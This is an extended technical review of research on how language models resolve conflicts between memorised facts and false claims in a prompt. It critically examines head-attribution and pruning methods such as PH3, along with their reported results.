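Larger models answered from memory more often. The rank correlation between size and the share of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals, where 1 would mean that every larger model used memory more than every smaller one. It was about 0.8 for authors and founders, partly because the GPT-2 models, and Pythia up to 2.8B, couldn't name the author of any book in the dataset even when the prompt contained no false sentence, so they had no memorised answer to give. Most models could name the capitals and official languages, and the correlation was weakest on those two relations.

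The trend also reverses above 2.8B parameters, the largest size Yu and colleagues tested. In the 2026 reproduction, Pythia-2.8B gave the prompt's city a higher probability than the other city on 29% of prompts, but the 6.9B and 12B models did so on 54% and 51%.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested each model only on facts it got right when it wasn't shown the false claim. Even on these facts, larger models in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families accepted false claims less often. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models accepted them at a high and fairly steady rate at most sizes, which fits the weak correlation of 0.14 that Fouilhé and colleagues found for that group on capitals.

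With other kinds of context, larger models can rely on memory less. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models several worked examples that consistently applied a false scientific rule, then a question to which the rule did not apply. Among answers that followed either the real rule or the false one, the share that were correct fell slightly, from 27.6% for the 0.6B version of Qwen3-Base to 24.1% for the 14B version. On capitals, larger models in the same family had shown a strong tendency to use memory more. Larger models store more facts, but they are also better at picking up a pattern from examples, and the second ability may have more influence when the prompt supplies a pattern.

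After pretraining, developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions or to reason at length. In Ministral-3, on average, the instruction-following versions gave the memorised capital 41 percentage points more often than the base models, and the reasoning versions 14 points less often. In Qwen3, further training made memorised answers 10 points less frequent. The effect evidently depends on how the further training is done, so a result for a base model may not hold for the chat model made from it.

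Fouilhé and colleagues counted a model as supporting the fact-frequency effect if its memory use correlated with the country's frequency at 0.3 or more and was at least 5 points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. Of the 31 models, 17 met both criteria. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, and the 14B versions of Qwen3 showed essentially no effect.

One explanation Fouilhé and colleagues offer is the amount of training. Pythia's developers trained it on 300 billion tokens and Qwen3's developers report 36 trillion, which may be enough to learn even obscure capitals firmly. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in model size and topic frequency combined. Larger models gain mostly on rarer topics, because they have already levelled off on common ones.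 If a model is on the flat upper part of the curve for every country, frequency would predict little. The other explanation is the frequency data. Fouilhé and colleagues could not search the training text of most models, so they used general word frequencies from the web, which may be a poor match for Qwen3's training text.

Another problem is that Qwen3-14B answered from memory on only about 1% of these prompts, regardless of country, so a frequency effect had almost no room to appear. Qwen3-Base-14B answered from memory on 21% to 32% of prompts in every frequency band, so it had room to show an effect, but it still showed no upward trend.

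### When the strength of a memory predicts the answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposes that the frequency effect is conditional, because the strength of a memory matters mainly once the model has committed to an answer. Five models were tested on 450 questions about films, books and people, grouped by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In one setting, a single false sentence came before the question. In the other, the conversation contained the model's own earlier answer, followed by a message that a new source disagreed, along with the same false sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

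| Model | Alone, obscure fact | Alone, well-known fact | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Four of the models accepted a lone false sentence almost every time, even about famous films. Once they had given an answer, all but Gemini stuck to well-known facts considerably more often than obscure ones. (DeepSeek's figures in the last two columns are low partly because it avoided choosing on about a quarter of the questions.) When the earlier answer was just written into the same message as the false sentence, introduced by "you said", Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence more than 90% of the time, and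 the difference between famous and obscure facts mostly disappeared.

The condition is too strict as a general rule. Pythia-1.4b and most of the other models that showed a frequency effect had made no earlier commitment; they were given only one false sentence and a question. A simpler explanation for both sets of results is that the strength of a model's memory can make little difference when the model follows the prompt on 98% of questions, and that the effect appears once something lowers that rate. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the five models that often didn't follow a lone false sentence, did show the effect in that setting. A similar ceiling can hide the effect of individual heads. A memory head may add more to the remembered answer for a famous film than for an obscure one, but not enough to change the model's answer in either case. Huang therefore recommends measuring probabilities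 instead of counting right answers when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

Explicit instructions had a much larger effect than the fame of the fact. When told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence on essentially all questions. When told to use their own knowledge, with the document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. Each model can therefore produce either answer from nearly the same prompt, so its network has to represent which source the user asked for.

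### Unrelated text and small changes of wording

Fouilhé and colleagues found that changes unrelated to the facts could matter just as much. When they inserted a paragraph of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B went from giving the prompt's city on 29% of prompts to giving it on 93%. When they put the same paragraph before the false sentence, the figure was only 41%. This would be surprising if the model simply copied whatever it read most recently, because the false sentence is closer to the question when the paragraph comes first.

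Unrelated text doesn't increase context answers in every model. The plant-cell paragraph lowered them by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3B base version of Ministral-3. A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised them in all 31 models.

In another test the prompt denied the false claim, as in "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives no reason to answer London. The share of Pythia-12B's answers that gave the city named in the prompt dropped from 51% to 9%, but the smallest Pythia model still gave the denied city 97% of the time. Pythia-2.8B gave it on 9% of prompts when the question followed directly, and on 64% when the plant-cell paragraph came in between. The experiments can therefore count plain repetition of a city name as "following the context", and a head that copies "London" from the prompt would be labeled a "context head" whether the prompt asserts or denies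 the claim.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. The researchers kept the false sentence fixed and compared five ways of asking, including the original question-and-answer form, the opening "The capital of Poland is", and the same opening with "Of course" in front. Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital on 0% of prompts in the question-and-answer form and on 95% after "Of course". (The abstract gives the maximum swing as 80 points, but the results show 95.) For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2% to 95%. The swing in the GPT-2 models was at most about 16 points, so this sensitivity would have been easy to miss in the models researchers studied first.

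The wording of the false claim also matters. Du and colleagues expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways each. On average, models were more likely to accept a claim phrased as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or credited to an authority, and less likely to accept one hedged with "might" or reported as somebody's belief. These differences seem fairly sensible, since one person's belief is weaker evidence than a reference book. It is less clear why putting "Of course" before the question reverses nearly every answer.

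### Heads chosen on one template

The 62,992 prompts vary the country and the city but not the wording. Scaling head 15.7 worked across all of them, so the result extends to countries outside the 200 examples used to select the head. These prompts don't test how the head behaves when the wording changes, such as after "Of course" or with an intervening paragraph about plant cells.

When a change of wording reverses a model's answers, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the same heads are still competing. If they are, and only the balance between them has shifted, the list of heads remains correct but the scaling factor may not. In the invented example, a factor of −0.7 on head A reduced Paris's lead by 2.55. If another wording put Paris ahead by 4, the same factor would leave it ahead by 1.45 and the answer wouldn't change. If different heads carry the answer under the new wording, the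 list itself is wrong.

The change in how Pythia-1.4b opened its answers is a specific reason for doubt about head 15.7. If reversing the head works largely by making the model start with "The capital of", the reversal should have less effect when the prompt already ends with those words and the country's name, as the bare opening does.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found evidence for the second possibility on other tasks. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, one prompt at a time, using several templates for each task. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, patching in a circuit that had promoted plural verbs on one sentence made the model favour singular verbs on another.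 The finding may not transfer to knowledge conflicts, because these models are small and the tasks involve no conflict with memory. However, later work on knowledge conflicts has also found heads whose effect reverses when a whole passage replaces the false sentence.

If the templates use different circuits, choosing heads by their average score over many templates may not work well, because the average may not fit any one template and a new wording may use yet another circuit. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between templates to judge how far to trust an intervention. For head 15.7, that would mean repeating the attribution under all five question wordings and checking whether the head still ranks near the top.

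## Locating memory heads and context heads: the PH3 study

Yu and colleagues started with individual heads and measured how much each contributed to the model's answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, started with whole layers, then examined the connections between particular words, and only then scored heads. They named the resulting method PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing".

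The researchers ran six experiments on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. The prompts had the same form as the France prompt. The researchers kept only countries whose capital the model could name unaided, then put a false sentence before the question. GPT-2 XL gave the memorised capital on 59.2% of these prompts and GPT-J on 37.5%. The researchers mostly analysed the prompts answered from memory separately from those answered from context.

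### Zeroing blocks by layer and position

In the first experiment, the researchers divided the prompt into six parts: the country, the relation ("capital") and the city in the false sentence, the country and the relation in the question, and the last token. For each part, they zeroed the MLP outputs over a window of about five neighbouring layers and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They then did the same with the attention blocks, each of which contains all the heads in a layer.

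Zeroing MLPs in GPT-2 XL had a large effect in early layers and little or none in late layers. Attention blocks mattered most at the last token, in the middle and late layers. Jin and colleagues suggest that early MLPs add information about each word and that later attention blocks carry the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

The MLP result is weak evidence for this by itself. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, so zeroing it may damage the model in general rather than remove a fact. Better evidence comes from the same 48-layer GPT-2 model on prompts without a conflict. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Cancelling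 early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

For their second experiment, Jin and colleagues borrowed another measure from Geva and colleagues, the *extraction rate*. They projected an attention block's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction whenever the top word matched the model's final answer. Attention blocks extracted the answer much more often than MLPs did, mostly in layers 24 to 48. In the earlier experiment without a conflict, at least one attention block had extracted the answer on 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP had done so on 31.3%.

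An attention block could score well here by only passing on a word that an MLP had already made prominent. Geva and colleagues checked this by looking up the answer's rank in the subject's vector just before each extraction. The average rank was about 1,000, so the attention block had promoted the answer over many other candidates. (Projection onto the vocabulary is only approximate, as they acknowledge, so the answer may have been more prominent in the vector than its rank suggests.)

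### Cutting attention from the last token

In the third experiment, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every head, over a window of about nine layers. Blocking attention to the relation in the question ("capital") in the early to middle layers made the model's answer less likely. Blocking attention to the country ("France") had the same effect in the layers after that. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the country.

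The false sentence affects the answer in the middle to late layers. On prompts that GPT-2 XL answered with the memorised capital, cutting attention to the false city made that answer more likely, while cutting attention to the country in the false sentence made it less likely. So "The capital of France is Rome" can help the model answer "Paris", because late heads retrieve the capital partly from the word "France" in that sentence. The "France" in the question also contributed, but less.

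Cutting a connection in some layers doesn't remove the information from the network. Another position may have picked it up earlier and can still pass it on, a problem that Geva and colleagues call leakage. They block a range of layers rather than one partly to limit leakage.

GPT-J showed similar trends, and Jin and colleagues summarise the process in three stages:

1. Early layers, mainly their MLPs, enrich the vectors at the words of the prompt with related information.
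2. Attention blocks carry the question to the last token, first the relation and then the country.
3. Late heads fetch the two rival answers. Some retrieve "Paris" from the vector at "France", and others copy "Rome" from the false sentence.

Geva and colleagues had already proposed these stages for prompts with no conflict. Jin and colleagues add a second source in the last stage and call the merging of the two answers there the "pivotal point" at which a conflict arises. But heads merge their outputs on every prompt, by adding them to the residual stream. The account is good evidence about where the two answers merge, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one answer rather than the other.

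### When the prompt contains both answers

The fourth experiment put a true sentence before the false one, as in "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is Rome." GPT-2 XL gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time. When the researchers cut attention as before, they found that the model copied the capital from the true sentence rather than retrieving it from the country's name. They conclude that some mechanism in the attention blocks distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge and selects between them.

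The 97.6% figure doesn't require such a mechanism. In the invented example from the first section, head B copies "Rome" and reduces Paris's lead by 2.1. If another head copied "Paris" from the true sentence just as strongly, the two effects would cancel out, and the lead would rise from 0.5 to 2.6. Counting only those two answers, the probability of Paris would rise from 62% to 93%, although nothing had compared the sources. Sentence order might also matter, since the true sentence came first in the template and the researchers don't report a run with the order reversed.

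The switch from recall to copying may be less complete than it looks. Suppose head A, which recalls "Paris" and adds 1.5 to its lead, does the same thing on both prompts. When the prompt contains only a false sentence, removing the head's contribution lowers the lead from 0.5 to −1.0 and the probability of Paris by 35 points. With both sentences in the prompt, the lead falls from 2.6 to 1.1, but the probability falls by only 18 points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities exaggerate effects near the point where the answer flips and shrink them elsewhere. Some real switching could also happen without any comparison of sources, because a head's attention weights add up to one, and a second "Paris" to read from could draw attention away from "France".

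### Labelling heads with gradients

The labels "memory head" and "context head" enter the study in the fifth experiment, before any path patching. Jin and colleagues gave each head an importance score based on gradients:

importance = average of | head's output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output |

The *loss* is low when the model gives a high probability to a chosen target answer. For the memory score, the researchers took prompts that the model had answered from memory. They computed each head's importance with the memorised answer as the target, then subtracted its importance with the prompt's answer as the target. For the context score, they took prompts answered from context and swapped the two targets. High memory scores and high context scores both appeared in the middle to late layers.

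The formula takes absolute values before averaging, which is a weakness because a head that pushes "Paris" down gets the same score as one that pushes it up by the same amount. The score shows which answer is more sensitive to the head, but not whether the head helps or harms that answer.

The sixth experiment partly makes up for this. The researchers labelled the top 5% of heads on each score, which is 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200, as memory heads and context heads, and chose another 5% at random for comparison. They then projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and counted how often the top word was the memorised answer or the prompt's answer. The memory heads extracted the memorised answer much more often than the context heads did, and the reverse was true for the prompt's answer.

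As groups, the labelled heads tend to promote the answers their names suggest, but the top word for a typical labelled head was usually some other word. In Jin and colleagues' plots for layers 24 to 48, the extraction rates stay below 40% for the memorised answer and below 50% for the prompt's answer.

### The path-patching scores

Jin and colleagues changed methods because, they say, gradients have another drawback. A gradient captures a head's effect through every route to the output, including routes through later heads, so it mixes the head's own contribution with theirs. PH3 therefore rescores every head using the basic form of path patching, with all other heads frozen at their original values.

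The context score of a head is the average, over prompts the model answered from context, of

[P(context answer) − P(memory answer)] in the original run − [P(context answer) − P(memory answer)] with the head patched

The memory score swaps the two answers and averages over prompts that the model answered from memory. The two scores also use different corrupted prompts, in which a token that stands for an unknown word replaces part of the text:

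| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A: |
| Corrupted, for the context score | The capital of France is [unknown]. Q: What is the capital of France? A: |
| Corrupted, for the memory score | The capital of [unknown] is Rome. Q: What is the capital of [unknown]? A: |

The first corruption removes the false answer, but the model can still recall the true one. The second removes the country from both places, so the model can no longer recall the true answer but can still copy "Rome".

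To illustrate the context score with an invented case, suppose the model answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.50, against 0.30 for "Paris", so the original difference is 0.20. Head B copies the city in the false sentence. Head D lowers the score of any city it reads in the prompt, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do with names. Head A recalls "Paris" from "France".

| Patched head | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Difference | Context score |
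|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, copies "Rome" | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.20 − (−0.10) = +0.30 |
| D, suppresses "Rome" | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.35 | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 |
| A, recalls "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |

A positive score means that the head's normal output supported the prompt's answer, and a negative score means that the output reduced support for that answer. Head A supports the rival answer but scores zero, because this corruption leaves "France" in place. Only the memory score would detect Head A's support for the rival answer.

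This matters because PH3 prunes heads from the negative end of one list. To make a model follow the prompt, it removes the heads with the lowest *context* scores, which are not necessarily the heads with the highest memory scores. In the table, it would remove D and could leave A in place. Real heads are less clearly separated than those in the table. Replacing "Rome" can change how much attention a head pays to "France", so a head like A would rarely score exactly zero. Still, successful pruning alone wouldn't show that the removed heads were the ones that recall facts.

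Most individual scores are small. For GPT-2 XL, the memory scores that Jin and colleagues plot stay below 0.02, which means that patching any one head changed the difference between the two probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. GPT-J's reach about 0.25. The low scores in GPT-2 XL could mean that many heads share the work. They could also come partly from the use of probabilities, because a head that supports an answer the model is already nearly certain of gets little credit. (The researchers describe the score as a change in "output logits", but their equations use probabilities.)

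### What the score can miss

Because all the other heads stay frozen, the score omits any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend, which is how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work. PH3 doesn't use the longer version of path patching that detects such heads. If GPT-2 XL has heads that select between memory and the prompt, as Jin and colleagues infer from the two-sentence experiment, the move from gradients to path patching may have made them harder to find, because the gradient scores included indirect routes.

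The unknown token is another possible problem. Replacing "Rome" with it removes any sign that the prompt named a city, so a head that responds to the presence of a city could get a high context score without carrying the information that the city is Rome. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word with a similar one, so that the corrupted prompt still looks like ordinary text. Pandere and colleagues avoided the problem in their own version of the experiment by replacing the false answer with the memorised one, so that "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" became "Lionel Messi plays the sport of soccer".

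They also compared path patching with a signed gradient score. In the six models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the two methods ranked heads similarly, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.85, though none was statistically significant on its own. The comparison covered only 20 heads per model, the ten with the strongest gradient scores for each answer, so it couldn't reveal heads that the gradient score had missed.

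The direction of patching also limits what a high score means. PH3 puts corrupted values into an original run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring original values in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. PH3 tests whether a head is necessary when the other heads' outputs cannot change in response. In the intact network, where they can change, the behaviour might persist without that head.

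### Are the two roles exclusive?

Jin and colleagues claim, based on the gradient scores, that memory heads and context heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity during knowledge conflicts". If that were right, removing a context head would weaken the prompt's influence without affecting recall. The extraction rates seem to support this, since each group of heads mostly retrieves its own kind of answer.

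But the measure can hide shared roles, because it records only the top word, so a head can never count as extracting both answers on the same prompt. A head that adds 2.0 to Paris, 1.9 to Rome and less to everything else counts as extracting the memorised answer, just like a head that adds 2.0 to Paris and nothing to Rome. The rates are also averages over groups, so they could differ sharply even if many heads in each group promoted both answers. The ranking doesn't rule out overlap either, because the two scores come from different sets of prompts and a head could be in the top 5% on both.

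A better test measures how strongly each head promotes both answers on the same prompts. Pandere and colleagues use an index for this:

index = (pull towards context answer − pull towards memory answer) / (|pull towards context answer| + |pull towards memory answer|)

The index runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head. The head that adds 2.0 to Paris and 1.9 to Rome scores −0.03, which is almost neutral. Head A from the first section, which adds 2.0 and 0.5, scores −0.6. In the six models, the sign of the index agreed with the gradient-based label for 55 of the 60 head assignments checked. This is good evidence that the labels describe which answer a head favours *more*, but it doesn't show that a head promotes only that answer, because a head with the right sign can still promote both.

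A head's index, even one of exactly −1, describes its behavior only on the prompts used to compute it. Li and colleagues found that some of the most influential heads switch between memory and context roles on longer passages. Jin and colleagues computed their scores on a single template, in which the false sentence always has the same wording and the question always follows immediately. On such prompts, a head that copies any city gets the same context score as one that copies a city only when it is stated to be the capital. Prompts that negate the claim, such as the ones Fouilhé and colleagues used, could distinguish the two.

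## What pruning the located heads changed

PH3 prunes the heads with the lowest memory scores to make a model answer from memory, and those with the lowest context scores to make it answer from context. Jin and colleagues did not change the model's weights, so users can switch the pruned heads back on.

They tried pruning 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15% of the heads and chose the best rate on 200 development examples. It was usually 5%, which means 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, or 80 of the 1,600 in LLaMA2-13B, the largest model they tested. This is a much broader intervention than rescaling one head, as Yu and colleagues did. (Li and colleagues, who later used PH3 as a baseline, describe the same six values as *numbers* of heads, but Jin and colleagues' own text and plots give percentages.)

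Two rates measure the result. If a model gives M memorised answers, C answers from the prompt and O other answers, then

memory use = M / (M + C + O)

context use = C / (M + C + O)

The published tables list only these two rates, but subtracting both from 100% gives the share of other answers, which match neither source. That share matters because a method can stop a model from saying "Rome" without making it say "Paris".

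### World capitals

Jin and colleagues tested eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, and two sizes each of OPT, Pythia and LLaMA2. On prompts like the France prompt, pruning to favor memory raised average memory use from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning to favor context raised average context use from 50.3% to 88.8%.

The memory result is more surprising, because Yu and colleagues had gained little by scaling up a single memory head. With PH3, every model answered from memory at least 86% of the time. The rate of answering from context varied more, from 68.9% in GPT-2 XL to 99.3% in GPT-J. Whether PH3 was used to favor memory or context, only about 3% of answers matched neither source.

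But these averages are for world capitals, the relation Jin and colleagues used to choose the heads, and the prompts are worded like the ones they used for scoring. Results on other relations are a better test of whether the heads handle memory and context in general.

### Other relations and other methods

Jin and colleagues tested the heads, without scoring them again, on three more relations: the official language of a place, the country a city is in, and the continent a country is in. They also compared PH3 with three alternatives.

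One was a plain instruction, such as "Please answer the question based on your internal memory, ignoring the given context." Another was to prune heads chosen by the gradient score from their earlier experiments. The third, *context-aware decoding*, runs the model with and without the context and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with the context − α · score without it

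Suppose Paris leads Rome by 0.5 when the prompt contains the false sentence and by 4 when it doesn't. With α = 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 0.5 − 4 = −3, so the model answers Rome. Jin and colleagues used this method only to increase context use.

Averaged over the eight models, memory use came to:

| Method | Capitals | Official language | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 27% | 37% | 28% |
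| Instruction to use memory | 21% | 15% | 23% | 22% |
| Pruning by gradient score | 72% | 38% | 46% | 38% |
| PH3 | 94% | 71% | 55% | 55% |

PH3 was clearly the best of these methods at getting models to answer from memory. It raised memory use by 44 percentage points on both capitals and official languages, although it chose the heads without using any language questions. The gains were much smaller on countries (17 points) and continents (27 points). They also varied widely between models. In LLaMA2-13B, memory use on languages rose from 1.6% to 71.2%, but in Pythia-6.9B, memory use on countries rose only from 41.3% to 41.8%.

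The instruction to ignore the context made the models answer from memory less often, the opposite of its intended effect. In LLaMA2-13B, it cut memory use on capitals from 60.6% to 0.4%. These older models are a weak test of instructions, though, because they mostly continue text. Prompting would probably compete much better with PH3 in a recent chat model such as GPT-5.5, which usually obeys an instruction to use its own knowledge.

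For context use, the picture is different:

| Method | Capitals | Official language | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 73% | 62% | 72% |
| Instruction to use the context | 85% | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Context-aware decoding | 78% | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Pruning by gradient score | 56% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| PH3 | 89% | 87% | 88% | 79% |
| PH3 plus the instruction | 98% | 94% | 96% | 93% |

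For context use, PH3 alone beat the other baselines only on capitals, although Jin and colleagues write that it "significantly outperforms other baselines". On the other three relations, context-aware decoding did slightly better on average, and on continents the instruction also beat PH3. Combining pruning with an instruction gave the highest average on every relation, so pruning does seem to add something the instruction doesn't. Pruning also takes less compute than context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token.

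Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds "universal memory and context heads" that aren't tied to one relation. The language results support this, but the country results fit it poorly. After pruning for memory, the models still gave the false country on 41% of prompts. Some of the pruned heads may work on many relations, while others mainly copy or suppress city names. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for universal heads in a model that had learned two contradictory facts about the same person in training. They found no evidence of attention heads dedicated to resolving such conflicts in general. These conflicts were within the model's memory, not between memory and context, so the result doesn't directly contradict PH3's.

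Jin and colleagues hope PH3 can prevent prompt injection, but they didn't test any attacks. Judging by the country figure, PH3 would be a weak defence, because it still let through 41% of single false sentences on a relation only slightly different from the one used to build it.

### From one sentence to a document

Jin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false sentence about each capital as a longer document, and they pruned the same heads as before. Pruning to favor memory raised average memory use from 62% to 88% across seven models. This average excludes OPT-2.7B, whose two percentages seem to be swapped in the published table. Pruning to favor context raised average context use from 40% to 69% across all eight models.

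The best evidence for transfer comes from LLaMA2-7B. It gave the memorised capital on 95.5% of the document prompts, far more often than on the single-sentence prompts, and used the context on only 4.0%. Instructing the model to use the context lowered that figure to 2.2%, whereas PH3 raised it to 73.4% and context-aware decoding raised it to 70.6%.

In the two Pythia models the method mostly failed. Context use rose only from 25.2% to 30.0% in the 6.9B model and fell slightly in the 12B model, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

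The authors take the overall transfer as a sign that PH3 doesn't rely only on the positions of words in the prompt. That seems right, since the false city's position varies across the documents. They also say that the method is "capable of understanding the external context", but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a head that copies any prominent city name could produce the same result.

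### Answers that match neither source

Before pruning, at most 1.1% of answers matched neither of the two sources, for any model and dataset. A larger share after pruning is therefore very likely an effect of the pruning.

Averaged over the eight models, pruning for memory had these results:

| Relation | Memorised answer | Answer from the prompt | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 94% | 3% | 3% |
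| Official language | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Country | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Continent | 55% | 32% | 13% |

PH3 fell short on countries and continents for partly different reasons. On countries, the pruned models often still followed the false sentence and rarely gave an unrelated answer. On continents, they also followed the false sentence fairly often, but a substantial share of their answers came from neither memory nor context.

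The averages hide much worse individual cases. Each row below gives the rates before and after pruning.

| Model and aim | Questions | Memory use | Context use | Other after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, for memory | Continents | 5.6% → 11.9% | 93.3% → 45.4% | 42.7% |
| OPT-1.3B, for context | Continents | 19.2% → 1.6% | 80.8% → 44.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-J, for context | Continents | 43.2% → 8.0% | 56.8% → 64.9% | 27.1% |
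| Pythia-6.9B, for context | Capitals, document | 74.8% → 34.4% | 25.2% → 30.0% | 35.6% |

Pruning LLaMA2-13B made it follow the false sentence 48 points less often, but memory use rose by only 6 points. Nearly all the remaining answers were ones the model hadn't given before, so the 48-point drop alone overstates the pruning's success. In OPT-1.3B, pruning that was meant to increase context use cut it by almost half.

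Jin and colleagues don't describe the other answers. Some may be nonsense, and others reasonable answers in an unexpected form. When the researchers added the instruction to use the context, the pruned OPT-1.3B gave the false continent on 92.1% of prompts, so it could evidently still find and copy the word. Pruning seems to have changed how the model responded to the bare question, much as reversing head 15.7 changed how Pythia-1.4b opened its answers. Without pruning, though, the instruction gave 93.3%, so there was no reason to prune in this case.

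The alternatives to PH3 also produced answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the context, often more than PH3 did. On capitals, context-aware decoding produced an average of 13% such answers, about four times as many as PH3. For Pythia-12B, context-aware decoding produced 31%.

### Questions with retrieved passages

The capital prompts are artificial, so Jin and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. They gave them five retrieved passages for each question and made sure at least one was relevant. They measured *recall*, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

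| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Instruction | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 |
| Pruning by gradient score | 45.3 | 55.0 | 50.8 |
| PH3, 1% of heads | 47.1 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| PH3, 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| PH3, 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| PH3, 3%, plus the instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

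The text reports an average improvement of 6.2 for PH3, but this figure matches the result for pruning combined with the instruction. Pruning 3% of the heads improved recall by 4.8 points on average, and the instruction alone improved it by 2.4. The gain from pruning is modest, and it is largest in GPT-2 XL, the weakest model. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so it could rise if pruning made the models copy longer stretches of the passages, even if their answers were no more accurate.

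Context-aware decoding slightly lowered average recall, although it had worked well on the short conflicts. This isn't too surprising, because most of these questions probably involve no contradiction between memory and the passages. The difficulty is finding the right answer in five passages, and a method that makes a model follow one false sentence may not help much with that.

### Why a head's score doesn't predict the effect of removing it

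All three models did better with 3% of their heads pruned than with 5%, which suggests that not every head on the list works against context. The later heads have weaker scores, and some of them are presumably useful.

Scoring also tests one head with all the others frozen, whereas pruning sets dozens of heads to zero together and everything downstream can respond. Self-repair can then undo part of the expected change. The heads can also interact. Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising later work by Li and colleagues, note that the effects of several interventions don't necessarily add up.

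In Jin and colleagues' plot for GPT-2 XL, the lowest memory scores are only about −0.005. Even if all 60 pruned heads scored that low and their effects added up, the difference between the probabilities of the two answers would change by only 0.3. Yet pruning cut context use from 40.8% to 0.6%. The comparison is rough because the researchers computed the memory scores only on prompts that the model answered from memory. Still, it suggests that much of the effect came through routes that the score leaves out, such as changes in where later heads attend.

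A score can include these reactions. In GPT-2 XL models trained on contradictory biographies of invented people, Pham and colleagues replaced the output of a whole attention layer and let the model recompute everything after it. They counted how often this switched the answer from one learned fact to the other. Replacing the most influential layer's output, which combines 25 heads, switched the answer in only 23.5% of cases. Intervening on selected heads from several layers worked better than intervening on a single layer. This kind of measurement is closer to pruning, but it doesn't separate a head's own contribution from the reactions to it.

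The tuning on 200 examples partly makes up for the mismatch, because it measures the effect of actually removing heads. But it adjusts only how many heads to prune, not their ranking. Jin and colleagues didn't compare PH3 with pruning the same number of random heads. Their comparison with heads chosen by gradient is a partial substitute. Pruning those heads worked considerably worse, so the choice of heads clearly matters. The score is therefore useful for finding a set of heads to prune, even if individual heads in the set don't do what their scores suggest.

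### Side effects

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions, such as tracking relationships across a text, and that they did not measure how pruning affected the model's general abilities. No later study seems to have tested PH3 on standard benchmarks of general ability.

Such a test could also miss the relevant damage. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) used a different selection method from PH3's to remove heads that seemed redundant for ordinary language modelling. The models then reproduced memorised passages verbatim 44 to 94% less often, but did as well or better on the benchmark used to select the heads, which measures how well a model predicts text in general.

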